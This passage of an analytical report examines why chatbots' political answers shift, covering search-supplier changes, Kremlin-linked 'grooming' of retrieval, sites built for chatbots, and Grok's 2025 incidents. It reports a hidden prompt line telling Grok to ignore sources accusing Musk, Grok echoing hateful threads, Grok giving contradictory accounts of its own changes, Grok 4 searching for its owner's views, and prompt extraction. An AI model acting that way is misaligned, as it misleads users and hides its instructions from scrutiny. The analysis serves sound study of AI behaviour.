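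If Reddit had blocked all AI crawlers, AI Mode and Perplexity would probably have cited it less too. A block on OpenAI alone would not explain why citations of Wikipedia fell at the same time. The cause was therefore probably either a setting at OpenAI or a change at one of its search suppliers.

Many analysts suspected a change at Google. Around 11 September, Google stopped accepting "num=100", a code that let automated tools fetch 100 search results at once instead of 10 or 20. According to Search Engine Journal, Kevin Indig, an adviser on search marketing, argued that the companies that sell search results to OpenAI could no longer easily reach the lower-ranked results, where Reddit threads often appear. He called this the likely cause.

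Sergei Rogulin of Semrush disagreed. Reddit appeared in Google's results for about 263 million search terms, and only 34 percent of those placements were between positions 21 and 100. The Google change should therefore have removed about a third of Reddit's links, but Reddit lost about five-sixths. He thought OpenAI was mainly trying to avoid citing certain sites too often.

That arithmetic is suggestive, but it holds only if ChatGPT's queries resemble the ones in Semrush's database and ChatGPT draws equally on every position. It also leaves out positions 11 to 20, which some tools may have lost too. The weekly snapshots can't show whether the fall began just before or just after 11 September. An earlier start would considerably weaken the case that Google caused it.

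Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)* reported that ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Wikipedia had risen sharply that summer, so part of September's fall may have been the end of a short-lived peak. Anyone who began measuring in August would have mistaken that peak for ChatGPT's normal behaviour.

Reddit's share of all ChatGPT citations fell again in August 2026, from an average of 3.83 percent between 18 July and 7 August to an average of 0.52 percent between 14 and 17 August, according to Promptwatch, a firm that tracks chatbots' citations. Klonick and DiResta note that the slide began on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches. Suganthan, in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*, also favours this explanation, but mentions a competing one, that Reddit had started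 to require a login on the older version of its site in July.

The dates fit the change in searches better than the login rule, though stored copies of Reddit's pages could have delayed the rule's effect. Reddit's citations also fell by 11 percent in Google's AI Overviews and 31 percent in its AI Mode, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), so a change at Reddit may explain a smaller part of the 86 percent fall in ChatGPT. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could have exaggerated the drop.

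A count of links does not show whether political answers changed. If ChatGPT had been using tenants' Reddit threads to answer questions about rent caps, losing those threads could have made its answers less favourable to caps. But ChatGPT could also have replaced the threads with pages that made the same case.

### Search engines that lean

Changing the search engine a chatbot uses can alter the slant of the pages it retrieves, even if the web stays the same. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo before the 2024 European and American elections. They collected about 4,360 first pages of results and counted the parties, politicians and issues that appeared in the headlines and web addresses.

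In the United States, issues that matter more to Republican voters made up 83 percent of the total for Google, or 62 percent without the economy, which both sides care about. The other three engines returned a more balanced mix. In Europe, all four engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political group, and more than polls, past election results or press coverage would have predicted. These are counts of mentions, so an article warning about a radical-right party counts the same as one praising it.

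The same researchers tested Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which in this test could not. On American issues, Copilot's mix closely resembled that of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If Copilot took its mix from Bing, switching it to Google's results could have changed its answers, for example by giving more space to immigration, without any change to its weights.

The European results make this less certain. In Europe, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right most often, as the search engines did, even though it had no access to them. Copilot, which had access, did not. The chatbot samples were also small, with 128 answers in Europe and 77 in the United States. The study clearly shows that search engines differ in slant, but it gives only limited evidence that chatbots pick up that slant from them.

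### What X promotes

The same company runs Grok and X, so a change in which posts X promotes could affect what Grok retrieves without involving an outside supplier. Such a change would matter mainly when Grok sorts its search results by "Top" rather than "Latest".

An observer could run the same keyword search on two dates, limit it to posts from a fixed earlier week, and save the results under both "Top" and "Latest". If "Latest" returned the same posts both times but "Top" ranked them differently, either X had changed its formula or users had reacted to the posts in the meantime. Saving the counts of likes and reposts would help to tell these apart.

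Any such change can affect only the answers for which Grok reads X. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) collected 400 answers from Grok 4.3 to questions about voting rules and disputed election claims. None of them linked to X. In October, Convovo found X among the results for 41 percent of the answers from Grok 4.7.

The difference between the two figures doesn't establish that Grok began to rely on X over the summer, because the tests used different versions of Grok and different questions. Convovo also counted what Grok retrieved, while de la Fuente and colleagues counted what it cited. In addition, the June test used Grok through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many companies' models, and that route may not have included the search of X.

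### Sites built for chatbots

Some people publish websites that they hope chatbots will use. One such site is the Ballot Brief, a collection of candidate profiles that its founder compiled with AI agents. With Promptwatch's help, Duncan and Schaul asked chatbots for a voter guide for one address in each of the nation's 3,100 counties. In September 2026, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers, more than any other source, and Copilot cited it in 75 percent.

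After the reporters showed their results to OpenAI, ChatGPT's figure fell to 4 percent in a second round of tests. OpenAI told them that it acts to improve answers when people bring problems to its attention, so the reporters' question probably caused the fall. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar case. After NPR gave Microsoft the searches for which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries. Researchers who share early results with a company should record the date, because sharing them may cause the next shift.

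Claude moved in the opposite direction. In the first round it relied on established guides from nonprofits, but in the second it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. Anthropic did not explain why. It may have changed its search tool, or the site may have risen in the search rankings.

It is less clear whether the Ballot Brief slanted the answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) presents it as partisan influence, but the mistakes that Duncan and Schaul list do not obviously favour either party. For instance, the site merged two candidates named Robert Garcia and gave several members of Congress the wrong committee posts.

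*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes other sites, of unknown origin, that target key House races. ChatGPT picked them up, while Google's products avoided promoting them. In a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots, 48.2 percent of 168 election answers cited partisan sites posing as local newspapers, according to *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

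Such a site could give a chatbot a new slant on a single House race within weeks of going online. The evidence would be a previously unknown web address that suddenly appears in many answers, and domain records usually show its registration date. ChatGPT and Google's products treated Huo's sites differently, so the slant might appear in only one company's answers and look as if that company had caused it.

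### Does the Pravda network steer chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a disinformation research group, reports that the network's output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000 in May 2025. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. It warned of "grooming", in which a publisher floods the web with falsehoods to get them into training data or the search engines that chatbots use.

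Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a different conclusion a month later. On 22 April they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts based on the network's claims. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

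Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and counted some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation. Much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent could come from the prompts and scoring, so the two tests do not show that chatbots improved between March and April.

They argue that chatbots cite Pravda where reliable sources have published little, a gap researchers call a data void. Of the 34 answers that linked to the network, 14 came from five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard. The other 20 came from five prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three prompts about falsehoods that major media had widely debunked. Nearly all the links appeared in Copilot, so the search product mattered as well as the subject.

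This is good evidence that the network's reach is narrow, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Lawfare describes Russian campaigns that exploit data voids in this way, and Riddle argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially. Both explanations predict links concentrated on obscure subjects.

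In explaining a shift, intent matters less than whether the answer would have been different without the Pravda network. A researcher could test this by blocking Pravda's sites in the search tool and repeating the questions. That would also separate the two forms of grooming, since a false claim that still appeared would have come from the weights or from other websites. The April test could not do this because each chatbot determined whether to run a search (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Additional methodological details appendix*).

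The wording of a question also seems to affect how often Russian sources appear. Odessa Journal reports a test with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine and related subjects. About 18 percent of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media, with a rate of just over 10 percent for neutral questions and about 25 percent for manipulative ones. A monitor who asked loaded questions on obscure subjects throughout the network's expansion might have recorded a growing pro-Russian slant in a chatbot that its developer had not updated. Neutral questions about well-covered events would probably have shown little change.

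### When the company changes the search

In all the cases above where outsiders changed the pages or the ranking, the chatbot's owner could truthfully say that it had done nothing. But if the owner switched search on, changed the search supplier or altered how the chatbot writes its queries, it changed the product, even if the weights are the same as before. NewsGuard's yearly comparison shows how easily the owner's changes get mixed up with those made by outsiders.

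NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten chatbots handled false news claims in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row below is what remains after subtracting the two published figures.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Did neither | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to live search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to decline and exposed them to unreliable pages. But the table shows that answers without the false claim also became more common, and The Decoder confirms that the chatbots debunked more claims than before.

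In 2024 the chatbots answered 69 percent of the prompts, and 26 percent of those answers were false (18 ÷ 69). If they had answered every prompt in 2025 with the same accuracy, the share of all prompts answered falsely would have risen from 18 to 26 percent, which accounts for 8 of the 17 points. Unreliable pages may explain the remaining 9, but so may harder questions, since the prompts the chatbots used to decline were perhaps the ones they were most likely to get wrong.

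The results for individual products also fit poorly with search as the only cause. Perplexity had been a search product from the start, yet it had the largest increase, from no false answers to 46 percent, according to TechBriefly (2025). NewsGuard did not definitively explain the change. Mistral's rate stayed at 37 percent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. The companies had therefore made at least two decisions, to search more and to refuse less, and the yearly totals do not separate their effects.

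A company can also make such a change without announcing it. The marketing firm Seer Interactive found that the share of Gemini's answers with citations fell from 99 to 76 percent between 16 February and 2 March 2026, and Google made no announcement. Gemini may have searched less often, which would have changed what the model read, or it may have searched as before and shown fewer links, which would not.

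A change to the search tool tends to affect many unrelated subjects at once, as when ChatGPT dropped both Reddit and Wikipedia, while a news event or a new website usually affects only a few. But the company may still be responsible for a narrow shift. If OpenAI cut back the Ballot Brief after the reporters' complaint, that decision would have changed answers to voters' questions but not answers on most other subjects.

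## What caused Grok's sudden shifts in 2025?

Grok's answers changed abruptly in February, May and July of 2025. Each time, many people suspected the owner, Elon Musk, and xAI eventually admitted that Grok had been running on instructions it should not have had. Retrieved material still mattered in two of the cases, because the February instruction was to ignore certain sources and the July instructions made Grok imitate the posts around a question.

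### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in the week of 17 February. When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it named Musk. On 23 February a user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of a line in Grok's prompt, reported by VentureBeat: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In a post that the Latin Times (2025) reproduced, Walls placed the line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

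Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real, which ruled out the possibility that Grok had invented it, as chatbots often do when people ask for their instructions. He blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, and wrote that xAI had reverted it at once and that Musk "was not involved at any point", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Futurism's *Get Grokked* found that Grok was no longer instructed to ignore sources.

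By the morning of 24 February, Grok's answers to Nolan again named Musk as an amplifier of disinformation, so the line disappeared within about a day of the screenshots. Nobody published the time at which the employee added it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) still described Grok as naming Musk on 22 February. If those answers were recent, the line was a day old when users found it, but if they dated from launch, it could have been there for most of a week.

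Testing Grok with search turned off would have suggested that the web, rather than this edit, caused the shift, because the line had little or nothing to apply to without search results. Giving Grok the same saved articles before and after the edit would have revealed the edit's effect, because Grok would have used the articles accusing Musk in only one of its answers.

On 13 April The Decoder noticed that Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump and now called the question inconclusive. It inferred a deliberate change, because the new answer survived rephrasing and appeared in both Grok 2 and Grok 3. Its appearance in both models makes new weights unlikely, since xAI would have had to retrain each of them to the same effect. But both models could have used the same prompt and the same search tool, on a web that by then held seven weeks of articles about this question. The cause remains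 unknown, and the change could have begun at any time in those seven weeks.

### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions on all kinds of subjects by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that experts and a South African court have rejected. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* lists such replies to questions about Medicaid cuts, the renaming of HBO Max and baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's salary.

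Retrieval was a plausible explanation at first. That week the Trump administration had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans, and Musk often posts about violence against white people there, so X probably had far more posts on the subject than usual.

But the news could explain only a change in answers about South Africa or refugees. A search for a pitcher's salary would not normally return posts about Afrikaner farmers. If an instruction to raise the topic produced an off-topic reply one time in five, and a busy news week did so one time in 10,000, a single such reply would favour the instruction over the news by 2,000 to 1. Users posted many such replies, whereas the ratio in the rent-cap example was only 1.2.

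A change to Grok's weights was harder to rule out from the replies alone. In 2024 Anthropic had amplified the parts of Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge, producing a version that kept bringing it up. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that a change to the system prompt was more likely in Grok's case, because that is the quickest way to change a bot's output if you don't care about side effects. The obsession also ended within hours, which is consistent with an edit that someone could delete.

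Late on Thursday, 15 May, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not publish the wording or name the person. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company later blamed a "rogue employee".

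xAI is the only source for this precise start time. The time is also ambiguous by an hour, because California was on daylight time in May and 3:15 AM standard time would have been 4:15 AM on local clocks.

Outsiders could check it against Grok's public replies. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from 7 March to 28 May 2025, about 85 an hour. An hourly count of replies that mention South Africa should show a jump on the morning of 14 May. However, the collection leaves out exchanges in which a post had disappeared, and Platformer reports that many of the replies were deleted. Missing replies could make the jump look smaller and later than it was.

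Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that in mid-May Grok also told a user it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. This reply is harder to explain, because the same edit, another edit, the user's wording or chance could each have produced it, and one reply is not enough to tell which.

### July: antisemitic replies

On 8 July a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in a Texas flood as "future fascists". In its replies, Grok linked the surname to "extreme leftist activism", praised Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with such hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler". In a June post quoted by eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

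Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Reporters pointed to a new instruction in the published system prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Experts who spoke to Czopek also mentioned Grok's training on posts from X. In June, Musk had asked users to supply "politically incorrect" facts for training, and many of the replies were false.

xAI gave its own account on 12 July, when it was still late on the 11th in California. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had begun adding old, discarded instructions to what the model read. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI held responsible. In substance, they told Grok:

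- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in the response;
- to reply just like a human and keep it engaging, without repeating what the post already says.

The company identified these lines with ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It concluded that the lines had led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce the leanings of earlier posts in the thread, including hate speech.

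The fullest copy of the statement, on a web page titled *groks instructies*, shows that the same code added other lines. One required Grok to mention any news or world event related to the post. Another forbade links and citations, so for those 16 hours readers were less likely to see where Grok's claims came from. If Grok's replies normally carried some links, most should have disappeared at about 11 PM on 7 July, which offers a way to check the timing.

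| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 5–6 July | Grok answers a question about who runs Hollywood by pointing to "Jewish executives" |
| 6–7 July | xAI edits the published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | The code change goes live |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies |
| 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the bot on X |
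| 9 July | xAI launches Grok 4 |

The two times in xAI's statement are 16 hours and 13 minutes apart, which agrees with its figure of 16 hours. But that window does not cover the Hollywood replies. Fast Company (2025) dates them to Saturday, and The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* notes that Gizmodo was already reporting them on Sunday 6 July, more than a day before the code change.

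Political answers may have shifted early too. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. The article appeared on the morning of 8 July, before the antisemitic replies had become major news.

Each of these early replies is weak evidence on its own. The user in the Hollywood exchange asked whether "a particular group" ran the industry, and such a leading question might have drawn a similar answer in June. But xAI's statement cannot explain these replies, so either something else had changed by 5 July or users had started asking different questions.

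The edit to the published prompt is the obvious possible cause of the answers that followed, but its date is uncertain. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* test that replayed old prompts, the "politically incorrect" line was in place by 6 July. The programmer Lucas Hansen, interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, dated the change to Monday 7 July. Both may be right, since eWeek reports several updates between Sunday and Tuesday. Neither date is early enough to explain a reply posted on Saturday.

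### Why neither "the prompt" nor "the posts" explains 8 July

According to xAI, the added instructions changed how strongly the surrounding posts influenced Grok's answers. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present. Surrounding posts are usually present on X, where Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8 percent of requests to Grok are replies inside an existing thread.

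Invented numbers show why an interaction frustrates the search for a single culprit. Suppose that a researcher counts hateful replies per 1,000 under each combination:

| | Ordinary thread | Thread with antisemitic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added lines | 0 | 5 |
| With the added lines | 2 | 200 |

Deleting the prompt lines would prevent 195 of the 200 hateful replies in the bottom-right cell, and deleting the antisemitic posts would prevent 198. Each cause therefore seems to account for nearly all the harm, and the two effects add up to almost twice the total, because nearly all of these replies required both causes. For the same reason, the harm can't be divided into a share caused by the prompt and a share caused by the posts.

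So Musk's remark about compliance and the reporters' suspicion of the prompt could both be partly true. Trolls supplied the material, and Grok had instructions to match the material's tone. xAI was still responsible for those instructions, and it knew that the public could post anything at Grok.

The dating also depends on how the code change interacted with users' posts. The change went live at 11 PM, but its effect would have stayed small until people posted enough hateful material for Grok to copy. Monitoring based on neutral questions outside any thread might have recorded no onset on 8 July, while monitoring of real replies would have recorded a sharp rise in hateful content, perhaps some hours after the update.

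Outside evidence supports the explanation that Grok copied users' tone. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, gathered 182,707 conversations involving Grok on X from March to October 2025 and ran its replies through software that detects abusive language. Reviewers then read the 366 flagged replies. Most of the abuse came when users asked Grok to play a character, or swore at it and got the same tone back. One insulting reply dates from 17 March, so this kind of rudeness was not limited to the 16 hours in July.

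That raises a difficulty for xAI's explanation. If the company had discarded the three lines, it had presumably used them before without an outbreak on this scale, so something else must have been different in July. It could have been the newly published line about "politically incorrect" claims, whatever Musk was announcing on 4 July, or simply the Steinberg account and the trolls it attracted.

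xAI's published account gives no figures for its ablations and does not mention testing the old lines with and without the new one. It did remove the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Staff may have thought that it contributed, or they may have removed it as a precaution.

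### How far to trust xAI's statements

xAI had better evidence than anyone else, and more reason to present it selectively. Its admissions deserve the most weight. A company gains little by falsely confirming that its chatbot had orders to protect its owner, so Babuschkin's confirmation in February is close to conclusive on whether the line existed.

His statement that Musk was not involved is much weaker evidence, because xAI would probably have issued it whether or not it was true. All three explanations also blame someone or something well below the leadership: a recent hire, a rogue employee and old code. They may all be accurate, but readers can learn almost nothing from them about whether Musk ordered any of the changes.

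Babuschkin's February explanation also changed as he added to it. He first wrote that the employee had acted without asking anyone for confirmation. The Decoder then reported that the change had gone unnoticed in a review before a larger update. Both accounts could be true if the reviewers barely looked, though they suggest different failures. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really edit Grok's prompt without review.

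In May xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its review process, and promised to publish its prompts and add checks. Seven weeks later its code was adding instructions to Grok. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that these instructions appeared nowhere in the published prompt history. Their absence fits xAI's account, because code that inserts text after the prompt would not change the published file. It also means that xAI is the only source for the wording of the July instructions.

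xAI's claim that the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model" needs the most care, because xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the outburst and had a commercial reason to clear its models of blame. The claim has some support, since xAI disabled only the bot on X, and Gold reports that people could still use Grok in its private tab. If the private version, running on the same weights, had answered the same questions normally that afternoon, the weights alone could not have been the cause. None of the news reports describes such a comparison.

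Even then, the weights would matter. Given the same three lines and threads, another model might have matched the users' slang but refused to praise Hitler. Whether an instruction to be engaging overrides a model's training to avoid hatred depends on that training. xAI found that the weights had not changed on 7 July, which explains what caused the shift but not why Grok's behavior was so easy to change.

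An outsider with access to Grok 3 in July 2025 could have repeated xAI's test by giving it the same posts with and without the lines in front of them. This is harder now because the old model names redirect to newer versions. Many of the original posts are also gone. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reported on 9 July that xAI was deleting them.

The deletions have already affected the research record. Migliarini and colleagues used software that checks for attacks on a group's identity, and it flagged no such replies in the whole seven months, including on 8 July. The researchers warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they collected their data, and they had also halved their sampling rate in July. Anyone using only their data might conclude that nothing unusual had happened.

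### The meme that outlived its cause

Grok 4, launched on 9 July, had different weights from the model behind the outburst, and xAI had already deleted the added instructions. Yet when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it sometimes answered "Hitler". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*, xAI said that the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme about its predecessor.

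This explanation is more believable than some of the company's others because the dates support it. The meme spread on 8 July, one day before Grok 4 launched, when xAI had almost certainly finished training the model. Grok 4 must therefore have retrieved text about the meme after launch, not learned it in training.

News about Grok's slant had thus helped produce more answers with the same slant. Grok is particularly exposed to this because it relies so much on X, where people discuss its behaviour. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, Grok cited X 40,624 times, more than three times as often as Wikipedia.

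Grok's references to Hitler in July 2025 had two causes. The first ended on the afternoon of 8 July, and the later answers came from coverage of the earlier ones. A monitor that asked Grok for its name every day that month would have recorded these references from 8 July until the middle of the month, across a change of model. Someone reading that record would naturally but wrongly infer a single fault lasting a week, probably one that xAI had trained into both models.

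How long such an echo lasts depends on how readily it feeds itself:

R = (new posts per repeated answer) × (repeated answers per new post)

If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the echo fades without anyone acting. If R is above 1, the echo grows until people lose interest, the search results change or the company intervenes. The first term will be high for a shocking answer that users often share. The second depends on how often people ask a question that leads the model to those posts. Few people ask a chatbot for its surname unless they have heard about the meme, so publicity raises both terms.

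xAI did intervene, by changing the prompt. The new line told Grok that outside sources about its own identity and preferences "cannot be trusted" and that it should avoid searching in such cases. Staff later added the words "even when asked". They announced the change on 15 July together with another, meant to stop Grok from looking up Musk's opinions. The meme itself stayed on the web, where a version of Grok without the new line could still have found it.

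The surname answer involved one odd question, but coverage of Grok's political answers could affect later ones in the same way. After February, a search for who spreads misinformation on X would have returned articles about Grok naming Musk, as well as articles about xAI suppressing that answer. Those results could have led Grok to name Musk more confidently than before, or to answer more cautiously because the matter looked disputed. Either way, reverting the prompt would not have restored exactly the answers users got before the edit.

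### Why asking Grok does not date a change

Throughout these episodes, users asked Grok what had happened to it, and reporters quoted its replies, which were unreliable. In one reply on 8 July, quoted by The Decoder, Grok credited "Elon's recent tweaks". Around 6 PM Eastern time that day, it described its posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration", but xAI later found that the model had not changed.

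After xAI issued its statement, Grok's explanation changed to match it. Engadget reports that one reply to a user blamed a bug for letting "deprecated code turn me into an unwitting echo for extremist posts". The reply reads like a summary of xAI's announcement, which Grok could have found by searching or received in its new instructions, so it adds no independent support to the company's account.

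Grok gave even more versions of its suspension from X on Monday 11 August. According to BOOM, the chatbot first dismissed a screenshot of the suspension as fake, then acknowledged the suspension. It told some users that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It told others that the cause was technical bugs, X's rules on hateful conduct or wrong answers that users had reported, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025). Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory reasons.

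X gave no official explanation for the suspension. Musk called it "just a dumb error" and added that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing down the Gaza explanation, but his second remark fits how these systems work, since the model has no record of what staff did to its account. If users on X are guessing that Gaza was the reason, the model may read their posts and repeat the guess in the first person.

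xAI has also posted its own statements from the Grok account, including its July apology. An employee probably wrote the account's 8 July message about working to remove the posts, since it appeared at about 7 PM Eastern, some 45 minutes after xAI says it had disabled the bot. A reporter who quotes "Grok" may therefore be quoting either the model or the company.

Asking Grok did work once, in February, when a user told it to "print out all instructions" it followed for the misinformation question and the offending line was among them, eWeek reports. This worked because the line was in the text the model was reading at that moment, so it only had to copy it. In May, Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered prompt. xAI confirmed that someone had edited the prompt but never released the wording, so nobody can tell how much of Grok's version was real.

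Search can make even a chatbot's copy of its own system prompt unreliable. When a user got Grok 4 Heavy to print a system prompt in July, Willison warned that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt online and printed that instead. A printed prompt is more convincing if the same wording comes back in many new chats with search off.

A printed prompt shows, at best, that a line was there when somebody asked. It contains no edit history, so it doesn't show when the line was added or what it replaced. Two dated copies, one without the line and one with it, would show that the change happened between those dates. No earlier copy of the search instructions came to light in February, so the start of that change remains uncertain by several days.

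## What if the chatbot looks up its owner's opinions?

xAI's prompt changes of 15 July 2025 also dealt with a second habit. Within a day of Grok 4's launch on the evening of 9 July, users found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion when they asked for its own. Neither "the model changed" nor "the web changed" describes the result well, because the model chose whom to consult and Musk's posts supplied the view.

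### A search for "from:elonmusk"

On 10 July the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations Grok provided concerned Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) reports that when Howard opened the list of cited X posts, all of them were Musk's. These counts come from one question, so they show how one-sided Grok's sources could be but not how often it looked up Musk's views.

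Simon Willison tried the question on a paid account and reproduced the behaviour at his first attempt. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the app displays them. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, gives the whole sequence:

1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, and that a search might help because the subject was controversial.
2. It searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict".
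3. It searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", a query that returns only Musk's own posts containing at least one of those words.
4. It wrote that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer".
5. It answered "Israel".

The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since it may not reflect what determined the answer. The search queries are better evidence because they record something the software did. Willison's question did not mention Musk, so Musk's name must have come from the model or its instructions.

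Another user asked the same question and got "Palestine". In that run, Grok searched for posts from its own X account, found none on the subject, and then searched the web for its previously reported stance. Willison knew of three runs, including his own, in which Grok looked up Musk's views, and one in which it looked up its own. Because users chose which runs to share, these don't show how often Grok does either.

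### Which questions triggered the search

Reporters soon tried other subjects. Engadget describes tests by TechCrunch. CNBC published its own tests in *Grok 4 appears to seek Elon Musk’s views when answering controversial questions* (2025), as did AFP in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025).

| Question | Who asked | What Grok did |
|---|---|---|
| Its stance on US immigration | TechCrunch | Searched for Musk's views and wrote a section on its alignment with them |
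| Its stance on abortion | TechCrunch | Searched for Musk's views |
| Should we colonize Mars? | AFP | Looked at Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response |
| Its choice for mayor of New York | CNBC | Suggested the Republican, Curtis Sliwa, citing concerns that Musk often raises |
| Its choice for mayor of New York | AFP | Studied polls, then looked for Musk's posts about the race and found none |

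Grok did not search for Musk's views on many other questions. It did not consult his posts when TechCrunch asked about innocuous topics, and The Decoder gives the best type of mango as an example of such a topic. For many other seemingly controversial questions, CNBC found no sign that Grok had searched for Musk's views, and AFP found that Grok did not cite him in most cases.

Small changes in wording also mattered. When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long table comparing each side's arguments, even though he had asked for a one-word answer. The habit seems to have depended on whether the user asked for Grok's own opinion.

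The Mars question does not fit that pattern, since it asks what "we" should do. But Musk runs a rocket company whose central goal is to settle Mars, so a careful researcher with no loyalty to him would look up his views. It is odder to give those views as the main response than to search for them. The questions on immigration and abortion are stronger evidence of deference because Musk has no special expertise in either subject.

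### Where the habit came from

Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and posted the text under his username, simonw (2025). The prompt contains no instruction to consult Musk, though one would be the simplest explanation for why Grok did so. Its instruction for controversial questions that needed a search was to find sources representing all parties, nearly the opposite of what Grok did. Willison also asked for the search tool's instructions, which did not mention Musk either.

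Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. The computer scientist Talia Ringer similarly suggested, in an Associated Press report published by The Journal as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, that Grok treated "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leadership. That would explain why the answer changed when Willison removed "you".

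xAI's statement of 15 July gave much the same account. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Knowing that it was xAI's model, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. Because Willison had published his guess four days earlier, the agreement between them is not fully independent, though xAI could inspect far more runs than he could.

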